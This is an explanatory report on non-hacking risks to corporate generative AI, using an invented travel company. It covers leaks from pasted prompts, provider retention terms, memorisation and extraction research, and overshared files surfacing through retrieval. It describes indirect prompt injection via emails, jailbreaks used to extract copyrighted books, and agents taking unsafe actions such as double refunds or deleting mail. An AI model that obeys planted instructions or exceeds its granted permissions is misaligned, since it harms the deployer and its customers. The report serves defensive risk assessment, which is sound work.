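# Protecting corporate generative AI from failures and attacks that are not hacking, and what independent expert assurance should cover

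## What counts as a failure or attack that is not hacking?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. It is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that a developer has tuned on huge quantities of existing text or pictures. Most companies use a generative AI system, which is the model together with the instructions, data, software and people around it in one deployment. These systems draft job advertisements, answer customers, summarise contracts and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as sending email or issuing refunds.

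Here, hacking means gaining access through flawed code, stolen credentials or a breached network. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) gives a more formal definition. It adapts VERIS, a scheme for recording security incidents that the telecoms company Verizon also uses in its breach reports. Under that scheme, a hacker accesses information without authorisation "by circumventing or thwarting logical security mechanisms", such as a login or an access check. The scheme has separate categories for misuse (a trusted person uses their access for an unintended purpose), social tactics (someone deceives an employee) and error. Incident records therefore had categories for harm without hacking well before chatbots arrived.

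Generative AI widens the range of failures and attacks that are not hacking, because the text a system is built to accept or produce can itself cause harm. An employee may paste a customer list into a chat window, a stranger may write a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, or the system may state a refund rule that the company never had. In each case, every login works and the code runs as its programmers wrote it, so a defence that looks for broken code or stolen passwords detects nothing.

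### One request, step by step

Ternwick Travel, an invented company, sells package holidays. Its staff use a chatbot, bought from a software vendor, to draft letters and summarise documents. Its customers use a public assistant on its website. Ternwick's developers built the assistant on another company's model, and it answers from Ternwick's documents. Ternwick also runs an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software. The agent reads the customer-service mailbox and can issue refunds.

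Suppose a customer asks Ternwick's public assistant whether she can cancel a trip to Lisbon on Friday and get her money back. Software first places the system prompt ahead of her question. The system prompt contains Ternwick's standing instructions, such as "answer only questions about travel, never promise compensation". In a step called retrieval, the software then searches the company's data stores for relevant passages and adds them. The stores often hold each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search for "cancel" also finds a clause about "withdrawing from a booking". The combined text, including the parts the customer never sees, is called the prompt.

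The model receives the prompt as one run of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data. In its catalogue of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of these systems to this lack of separation. Only the model's training makes it give Ternwick's instructions more weight than a sentence in a retrieved document.

The model then computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in a volume on generative AI, describes false statements as a natural result of this design, since the output follows statistical patterns in the training data that usually, but not always, match the facts. The software also normally picks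 tokens with some randomness, so the same input can produce a different output each time. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, counts this variation among the risks built into any such model. Ternwick's customer may get the right cancellation rule on Monday, and her husband may type the same question on Tuesday and get a wrong one.

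Before the answer reaches the screen, it may pass through a filter, which is separate software or a second model that blocks or flags text. Some systems also filter their input. The customer then reads the answer and decides what to do about her trip. This step is as much a part of the system as the others, because a wrong answer does little damage if somebody checks it.

The refund agent runs its model in a loop until the task is done. The model can write commands as well as sentences, such as a command to look up a booking or refund £400. A tool, meaning ordinary software connected to the model, executes the command, and the result is added to the prompt for the next run. Output that would only mislead a reader of the public assistant can therefore cause the refund agent to pay out money.

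### Six routes to harm

1. **Secrets typed in.** A Ternwick manager pastes a confidential hotel contract into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. The contract has left the company through the normal working of the product.
2. **Secrets given out.** The system shows somebody what that person should not see: another customer's booking, a director's salary, the system prompt, or a passage of training data that the model has memorised, that is, stored closely enough to reproduce.
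3. **Planted instructions.** An outsider puts a sentence into an email or web page, and the model follows it as if it came from Ternwick. The usual name is prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator did not intend. It is indirect when the text sits in material that the system reads, as here.
4. **Wrong output.** The assistant invents a cancellation rule. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination, but an outdated rule or a biased job advertisement belongs here too. Nobody needs to have meant any harm.
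5. **Deliberate misuse.** A user turns the system to a bad purpose of his own, such as writing fake hotel invoices. If the model refuses, he may try a jailbreak, a wording that gets it to produce what its makers trained or told it to refuse.
6. **Unsafe actions by agents.** With no attacker anywhere near, the agent refunds the same customer twice, or deletes a folder of complaints while tidying the mailbox.

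One incident can involve several of these routes. An instruction planted in an email to Ternwick might make the agent send out other customers' bookings and then pay the sender a refund. A planted instruction can also lead to ordinary hacking. NIST notes that security researchers have used indirect prompt injection to run malicious code on a machine remotely.

### Where the boundary is disputed

Prompt injection is the hardest case to classify. The attacker breaches no code and steals no password, but an outsider still directs a company's system, which is what most people mean by hacking. Under the VERIS definition, whether it counts as hacking depends on whether a system prompt is a "logical security mechanism". A system prompt forbids things, as an access check does, but it seems too unreliable to qualify. A model follows it only most of the time, while software applies an access check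 every time.

NIST and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, nonetheless treat prompt injection as a security weakness. NIST likens the mixing of data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten in order. The table shows the six routes beside that ranking and the twelve risks that NIST named in 2024. NIST calls hallucination "confabulation".

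| Route | OWASP 2026, with rank | NIST 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets typed in | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Data privacy; intellectual property |
| Secrets given out | Sensitive information disclosure (2); hidden context exposure (8); vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Data privacy; intellectual property |
| Planted instructions | Prompt injection (1) | Information security |
| Wrong output | Misinformation (7) | Confabulation; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance |
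| Deliberate misuse | Prompt injection (1), so far as it takes a jailbreak | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; information integrity |
| Unsafe actions by agents | Excessive agency (3) | No entry of its own |

The match is loose, and some entries fall outside it. OWASP also ranks supply chain risks (4), data and model poisoning (5), unbounded consumption (6) and improper output handling (10). Unbounded consumption is heavy use that runs up bills or stalls the service. Improper output handling means that other software acts on a model's output without checking it. NIST adds environmental impacts and risks from third-party components. The empty cell for agents probably reflects the date, since few companies had let a model act unattended in July 2024. NIST's 2025 catalogue does cover agents, but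 only under attack. It leaves out plain inaccuracy, so a company that worked from that catalogue alone would not examine the invented cancellation rule.

OWASP's ranking also needs some care. OWASP tested its experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents and found that the two differed on prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's view is that companies fight injection hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, and the project's sponsors include firms that sell protection against these attacks. The ranking of sensitive information disclosure is better supported, because the experts' judgement broadly matches the incident record. Misinformation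 ranks only seventh, although it is among the most frequent risks in that record.

Microsoft counts the same technique as a security flaw or not depending on whom it harms. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays outside researchers who find security flaws in its Copilot assistant, including "inference manipulation", which Microsoft defines as manipulating the model's response to individual requests without changing the model. The top listed award for inference manipulation is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection. The program typically pays nothing for prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for extracting the system prompt. Reports of harmful content go to the same portal under a different label, "AI derived harm". *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes weaknesses in AI as lying outside traditional threat models, which makes them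 harder to classify, report and even repair.

For Ternwick, the definition of "hacking" matters less than having someone look for each of the six routes. A security team that defines the word narrowly may reasonably assume that most of them are someone else's job.

### Who controls which part

The provider makes the model, the vendor sells a product built on it, and the deployer puts that product to use. One firm can fill more than one role. Ternwick deploys all three of its systems, and its developers also did a vendor's work when they built the public assistant.

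These roles determine who controls each part. The provider chooses the training data and trains the model to refuse certain requests. It can also replace the model with a newer version, sometimes without adequate notice, so a system that worked in March may fail in April. A vendor typically writes the system prompt, adds filters and builds the connections to other software. Ternwick decides which documents the system can retrieve, what staff may type, what the agent may do and who checks the results.

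Van der Meulen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk. Embedded risks come with the technology and exist before the deployer makes any decisions. They stem from the training data, the model's behaviour and changes from updates. Enacted risks come from the deployer's own choices, such as how it words a system prompt, what permissions it grants an agent, and whether a person must verify an output before anyone acts on it. The researchers drew this distinction from 62 interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations in the first half of 2025. Such interviews show what problems experienced people have met, but they do not measure how often each kind occurs.

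Whether a risk is enacted or embedded also depends on whose point of view is taken. When the vendor of Ternwick's staff chatbot picks a weak filter, the risk is enacted for the vendor but in practice embedded for Ternwick, which can neither see the filter nor change it. A buyer therefore has to ask who made each choice as well as what the choice was. The briefing recommends managing embedded risks, which a company cannot remove, through careful vendor selection, contracts that require notice of changes, and independent evaluation. The last of these includes assurance, which is an independent party's reported conclusion about a system or its safeguards, based on evidence and stated criteria.

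Ternwick is responsible for reducing enacted risks, and a long-established rule for doing so is least privilege, which means giving a person or system only the access its task requires. SC Media reports that OWASP calls the opposite condition "excessive agency", where a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Ternwick's agent needs to read incoming mail, look up a booking and refund the card that paid, but it doesn't need to delete mail, open the payroll folder or send money to an account named in an email. If the connecting software prevents those actions, the text the model produces matters much less. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends designing the whole system this way, on the assumption that somebody will eventually bypass the model's instructions.

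### Rare failures and repeated tries

Because output varies from run to run, a single good answer proves little, and a failure that looks rare in a demonstration may be routine in service. Let p be the chance that one try fails. The chance that it goes well is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

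1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 100 tries and above 99.99% over 1,000. A public assistant that holds 1,000 conversations a day and fails in 1% of them will fail about ten times a day, though nearly every customer would call it reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to a vendor's test results. A system that fails one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure, so a clean run is weak evidence of reliability. It takes about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

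In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the formula to show how repetition alone raises an attacker's success rate, but they warn that the formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attacks adapt. Both conditions are common. Suppose the one per cent average failure rate comes from a few questions that the assistant always gets wrong and many that it never does. The assistant then fails the first time someone asks one of the hard questions, and never fails on the easy ones even if they are asked a hundred times.

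A determined attacker's attempts are not independent either. He reads each refusal and changes his wording, so his chance of success can rise with every attempt, and a p measured on ordinary customers does not predict it. NIST notes that some attacks work across many different requests and that some found on one model also work on others, so Ternwick's assistant may fail on the first try against wording that an attacker developed elsewhere.

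## How does confidential information escape through the prompts employees type?

When Ternwick's manager pastes the confidential hotel contract into a public chatbot to get a summary, the chatbot's provider receives a copy. The account she used mainly determines what the provider may do with that copy. A personal account, free or paid, comes with consumer terms that she accepted on her own, while a company account comes with business terms that Ternwick agreed to and may have negotiated.

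### The contract's journey

The text first travels from her browser to the provider's computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, encrypts business customers' data on the way and in storage, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Encryption stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading the contract, but the provider still has access to it because its computers have to decrypt the text before a model can summarise it.

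AI browser extensions often collect whatever page the user is viewing, so the manager can share another copy of the contract just by opening it. In the average company, more than 15% of users had installed AI extensions without authorisation, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

Next, the provider stores the chat. The table shows the terms for ordinary chats in late 2026. They come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, its business counterpart *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic makes the Claude models. An API is the connection through which a company's own software, such as Ternwick's public assistant, sends prompts to a provider's model.

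| Service | How long the provider keeps a chat | Does the provider train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the company's administrators choose | Not by default |
| OpenAI API | Normally up to 30 days | Not by default |
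| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training | If the user allows it |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Not unless the company opts in |
| Claude API | Normally up to 30 days | Not unless the company opts in |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months by default | Yes, unless the user turns off a setting |

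These periods have exceptions, and deleting a chat removes less than most people would expect. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, and the file then remains unless the user deletes it too. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years, even for a business customer. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its reviewers have read them, even if the user deletes them.

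People may also read the contract. OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to read personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google tells users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Business terms limit this access but do not end it. *ChatGPT privacy policy*, a guide by the privacy-software company Usercentrics, lists engineering support, suspected abuse and legal compliance as reasons OpenAI staff may access data from its API and its smaller business plan.

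The two kinds of account differ most at the training step, but personal users can opt out of training, and sending feedback can partly undo that choice. If a Gemini user has turned the training setting off and then sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Reviewers may read that material, and Google may use it to improve its models. If people opt out after their chats have been used for training, Anthropic stops using those chats for future training but cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

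### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer once it has returned the answer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's standard version covers the API and some uses of its coding tool, but not the ordinary chat windows of Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, where a manager would paste a contract.

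Even within the API, some features need to store data. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, and keeps data from batch processing, which handles many requests together, for 29 days. It warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A developer at Ternwick could therefore turn one on, see no error message, and send data that the agreement doesn't cover.

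The terms can also change. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that software that checks each prompt and then discards it will miss attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one request and espionage campaigns spread over many sessions. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, and reviewers who open flagged material leave a record that they cannot alter.

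Banks and other regulated customers objected. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, which is to let customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the data, but warnings go to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a phased introduction starts in autumn 2026, and eligible customers could use some of the affected models with zero retention in the meantime. OpenAI has promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models. A company that chose a provider in 2025 because it offered zero retention needs to reread its contract.

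### Duties to the people named in the prompt

If the manager pastes a customer list instead of a contract, data-protection law applies too. European and British law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Under Anthropic's business terms, the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Ternwick therefore keeps the main duties. It needs a lawful reason to put the list into a prompt, should send no more than the task requires, and must have a contract that binds the processor. OpenAI offers business customers such a contract, called a data processing addendum.

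Ternwick has no such contract when an employee uses a personal account. Google's consumer notice, for example, relies partly on Google's legitimate interests in improving its products, so Google uses the data for its own purposes. If a customer then asks Ternwick to erase her data, Ternwick cannot access the copy in an employee's private chat history and may not know it exists.

The paste can also legally count as a data breach, which the company may have to report to the regulator within 72 hours. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several such reports. In one, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' details into a chatbot against the practice's rules.

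### How often it happens

The best figures come from software that records what people do on company devices. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on such devices, up from 15% a year earlier, where regular use meant opening an AI service at least once every 15 days. A press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly describes the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI". The figure covers use "authorized or not", according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

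The share of AI users who reached these services through non-corporate accounts is a better guide to unapproved use. It fell from 72% to 67% in a year. If both percentages describe the same group, though, the share of all employees who used AI through such accounts rose from about 11% (72% of 15%) to about 30% (67% of 45%). These figures don't measure what employees typed, and many may have entered nothing sensitive, such as a request for help wording an email.

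To see what data employees send, Verizon used records from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive material leaving a company. The records held 858,440 events in which users sent data to AI tools that their employers did not trust. Source code was by far the most common type of data. Research and technical documents made up 3.2%, or roughly 27,000 events. These figures count alerts, so one careless employee can produce hundreds, and the software misses whatever it does not recognise.

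IBM's yearly study of breach costs covers only organisations that have had a breach, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) confirms that it is based on interviews. In IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025), one in five of 600 such organisations reported a breach due to shadow AI. For the 2026 edition, which covers 602 organisations, Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%. Because the study excludes organisations that haven't had a breach, the 43% can't be used to estimate how likely Ternwick is to have an incident. It is also a poor measure of leaks through pasted text, since an incident can involve an unapproved tool in other ways. Both studies suggest rapid growth, but neither establishes how many confidential documents have reached someone who misused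 them.

### Samsung, and chats that reached strangers

The best-known case dates from spring 2023. Samsung's semiconductor division had just allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT, and Korean newspapers reported three leaks within about three weeks. One engineer pasted in faulty source code to get it fixed. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment. A third transcribed a recorded meeting and asked for minutes. All three were trying to do their jobs, which is still the usual pattern. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches that Verizon attributed to insiders misusing their access. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices. There is no public evidence that the code reached a competitor.

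In other cases, strangers did see people's chats because of ordinary mistakes. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to the internet without a password.

In July 2025, Google's search results also exposed thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and made discoverable by ticking a box. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option. Weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, which published conversations without warning when users pressed "share".

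Shared links in ChatGPT Business do not expose chats to outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, but only the Enterprise plan lets a company switch sharing off for everyone.

### When a court wants the chats

Stored chats can be used as evidence, and a court can order a provider to keep chats it had promised to delete. A federal court in New York gave OpenAI such an order in 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), written while the company was fighting the order, it covered the free and paid personal plans, ChatGPT Team (a business plan) and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan or API customers with zero retention. A small company that had paid for business terms could therefore find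 that its deleted chats still existed.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept some data from April to September that year. In November 2025 the court also ordered it to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a senior judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing identifying details protects users' privacy, but it does much less to protect trade secrets in the text.

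Involving a lawyer does not automatically protect a chat either. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, used the consumer version of Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena and later sent the results to his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges. He claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyer and client, and work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation.

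Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in February 2026 because the chats were not confidential and Heppner had not written them at his lawyers' direction, according to the law firm O'Melveny's note *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). HSF Kramer, another law firm, reports in *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) that the judge knew of no earlier case on the question.

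One trial court's ruling does not settle the law. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan treated the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff without a lawyer as protected work product. A business account might answer Judge Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but the chatbot would still not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and advises companies to have counsel oversee any use of AI in legal matters. Agents found the documents in Heppner's home, so no retention setting at Anthropic would have helped him.

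### Could the secret turn up in a stranger's answer?

A chatbot can learn a pasted secret and repeat it to a competitor, as many people fear, only if several things happen. The provider first has to use the chat for training, which business terms exclude by default. The passage then has to get through any selection and cleaning the provider applies. The model has to memorise it, which is much more likely for text that appears many times in the training data than for a contract pasted once. Finally, someone else has to type a prompt that draws the passage out, and recognise it as genuine among the plausible text the model also makes up.

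All of these steps have to happen, so the overall chance is smaller than the chance of the least likely step. For one hotel contract, it is probably very small. The risk is higher for text that many employees paste repeatedly, such as a block of source code or a password inside it.

There is little direct evidence that secrets employees type into a chatbot resurface in other customers' answers. The closest case dates from January 2023, when Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff after seeing ChatGPT answers that closely resembled internal material. Employees' chats are an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and its model's training text mostly ended in 2021. No well-documented case has appeared since. That is only mildly reassuring, because the victim would seldom learn of a leak and outsiders cannot inspect the training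 data. Still, the known exposures came through bugs, open databases, shared links and courts, so a company should address those first.

### Which safeguards reduce leakage?

No published study seems to have measured leakage before and after a company introduced any of the usual safeguards, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Critics of AI bans argue that bans push employees' use out of sight, which is plausible but unproven. The large share of staff on non-corporate accounts fits that view, but Verizon did not compare companies that ban AI with companies that allow it. Its figures also cover only company devices. If Ternwick banned chatbots and its staff moved to their own phones, the traffic would disappear from such records just as it would if they had stopped using chatbots.

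Providing an approved tool gives employees a reason to use AI where the company can see it, but the small fall in the share on non-corporate accounts suggests that many still don't. Ternwick can also configure its browsers to accept only company accounts on AI sites, though this too works only on its own devices.

Business contracts have had at least one real test. The 2025 preservation order exempted Enterprise and zero-retention customers but applied to the others, so the type of contract determined whose deleted chats were kept. Ternwick should check which product and features a retention promise covers, and ask for notice of changes. A business contract does not protect text that an employee pastes into a private account.

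Before a user sends text, DLP software compares it with patterns, such as the format of a card number, or with fingerprints of known documents. It then warns the user, blocks the text or records the event. Verizon's 858,440 events show that the software catches a great deal, but the share it catches can't be calculated from them. It detects card numbers well but often misses a planned merger described in ordinary words.

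False alarms also limit this software. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts contain a secret, and that the software catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless prompts. It will stop 90 secrets, miss 10 and raise 495 false alarms, so about five in six alerts will be wrong. Staff will then press the company to loosen the settings.

Limiting who can open a document also limits who can paste it into a prompt. In IBM's 2026 study, strong control over identities and access was associated with breach costs about $226,000 lower, where the average breach cost $4.99 million. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM examined each factor in isolation and did not establish that stronger control caused the lower costs. The figure also covers breaches of every kind, not only leaks through prompts.

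Training is the only safeguard that still applies when an employee uses a private phone. It can teach habits that the software cannot enforce, such as replacing names and prices before pasting, or not sending feedback on a confidential chat. A yearly course for everyone may be a poor way to teach them, though. Verizon's contributors have long found that a small group of people commits a large share of policy violations, so Ternwick would probably gain more by finding out who pastes most and what they need the chatbot for.

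## Can the system reveal information to people who should not see it?

A system's answers can also reveal information from the model's training data, documents that retrieval adds to the prompt, other users' sessions or the system prompt. For most companies, the retrieved documents probably matter most because they include salaries and contracts, but researchers have paid more attention to training data.

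### How a model memorises a passage

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make each actual next token in the training text slightly more probable. A passage that appears once shifts the weights a little, and training on millions of other passages then shifts them in other directions. If a passage appears hundreds of times, the shifts add up until the model gives each of its tokens a high probability, given the tokens before it. Even so, the legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that a model memorises some of its training passages and not others.

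Researchers usually detect memorisation through extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce its training text. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The usual minimum match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). A five-word match, such as "please find the attached contract", is almost no evidence of memorisation.

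Most of these tests make one attempt, with the software always picking the most probable token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this method can miss passages the model is likely to reveal over repeated attempts. In one of their examples, the single attempt did not produce the passage, but with ordinary random picking, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts produces the passage is 97%.

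They then tested 10,000 emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. The emails were part of the training data for Pythia, an open research model. A version with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of the emails in the single-attempt test and up to 9.04% over a very large number of tries. For a version with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Emails from outside the training data almost never appeared, so luck explains very little of this. The rates apply to an attacker who already has the start of each email, and the models tested are small and now old.

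### From short snippets to whole novels

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and phone numbers. Two years later, researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get ChatGPT to produce training text.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the extraction of much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation and, if the model complied, kept asking for more. Without a jailbreak, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after an automated jailbreak that took 258 tries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took 5,179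 tries and refused to continue after the first chapter, so the researchers extracted only 4.0% of the book.

The researchers mainly chose books that they knew another model had memorised, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the providers. Still, the results show that the providers' safeguards could fail even for one of the world's most recognisable texts.

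Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, can weaken those safeguards. Ternwick might fine-tune a model to write in its house style. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest passages ran to more than 460 words, and fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Training a model to refuse such requests seems to hide memorised text without deleting it.

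The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper, who also worked on the 2025 experiments, points out that it counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 answers for each excerpt, and that the summaries may have given away some of the wording. The paper's own breakdown supports the concern about short matches. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues answer that comparisons with unrelated books show far fewer chance matches than their totals. For a few books, the long runs, which Cooper accepts as genuine, are strong evidence on their own. With GPT-4o, they covered 69% of *Coraline*.

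If Ternwick publishes a brochure in which its chatbot has repeated a page from a guidebook, Ternwick may face a copyright claim. The law is unsettled. Two American judgments, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that training on books can be fair use, within limits, but Ahmed and colleagues note that neither set of plaintiffs had shown substantial extraction of their works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Running marketing copy through a plagiarism checker before publication is a cheap precaution.

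### Cleaner data and differential privacy

Removing duplicates before training addresses the main known cause of memorisation. Software finds exact copies easily but can miss near-copies, such as the same complaint quoted in ten replies. Software that removes personal data can similarly delete phone numbers but miss phrases that identify someone, such as "the only wheelchair user on the March cruise".

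Ternwick can apply either measure only to its own fine-tuning data, and it should first ask whether confidential data belongs there. A model's weights have no access list, so anyone allowed to use the model can try to extract whatever it has memorised. Text that only some employees may read is better kept in a document store, where software can check who is requesting it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. During training, software limits how far any one passage can shift the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. For every possible result of the training, the following then holds:

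P(result with the passage) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the passage) + δ

Here P means probability, e is about 2.718 and δ is a tiny allowance. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a small Google model from scratch with ε = 2, so including a passage can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4, apart from δ. They tested roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary model in the same family showed some. The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens at a time, so it is weaker for text that occurs in several passages.

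Training with differential privacy makes models much less accurate. Sinha and colleagues rate their model, VaultGemma, as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary Google model of the same size.

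Their fine-tuning results are closer to what Ternwick might do. They fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles that included AI products launched after its original training. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but fine-tuning with ε = 16 reached only 33.8%, and ε = 8 gave 31.6%, no better than before. This is because the noise that hides rare secrets also hides rare facts. The formal guarantee at ε = 16 is also weak, because it allows a factor of nearly nine million. Newer and larger models may lose less, but a company that fine-tunes a model to teach it facts should expect differential privacy to make this harder. Private fine-tuning also does not protect anything the model had already memorised.

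### Ternwick's salary file

In 2023, Ternwick's HR manager wanted a colleague in finance to check a salary spreadsheet. The quickest way was to make its folder, "HR misc", readable by all staff, and she forgot to change it back. This did no harm for three years because nobody looked in the folder.

Ternwick then connects its staff chatbot to the company's files. A booking clerk preparing for her pay review asks what team leaders earn. Because retrieval searches by meaning, it finds a spreadsheet of their pay that she has never heard of. The software confirms that she has permission to open the file and adds the rows to the prompt. The model answers with names and figures. Nothing has malfunctioned. The file's permissions were always too loose, but before the chatbot, staff who didn't know about the file were unlikely to find it.

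Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, also draws on the emails, chats, documents and meetings that a user has permission to access (Microsoft, 2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warns that many organisations rely on "security by obscurity", so Copilot can bring up files an employee could always have opened but would never have come across. Business Insider had already reported in November 2024 that Copilot had let customers' staff read HR documents and chief executives' emails. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide to finding overshared files.

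How often AI systems reveal information to people who should not see it is unclear. TechRadar (2025) reports that, according to the data-security vendor Concentric AI, Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from the vendor's own customers and counts all access, including by people whose job is to read those records.

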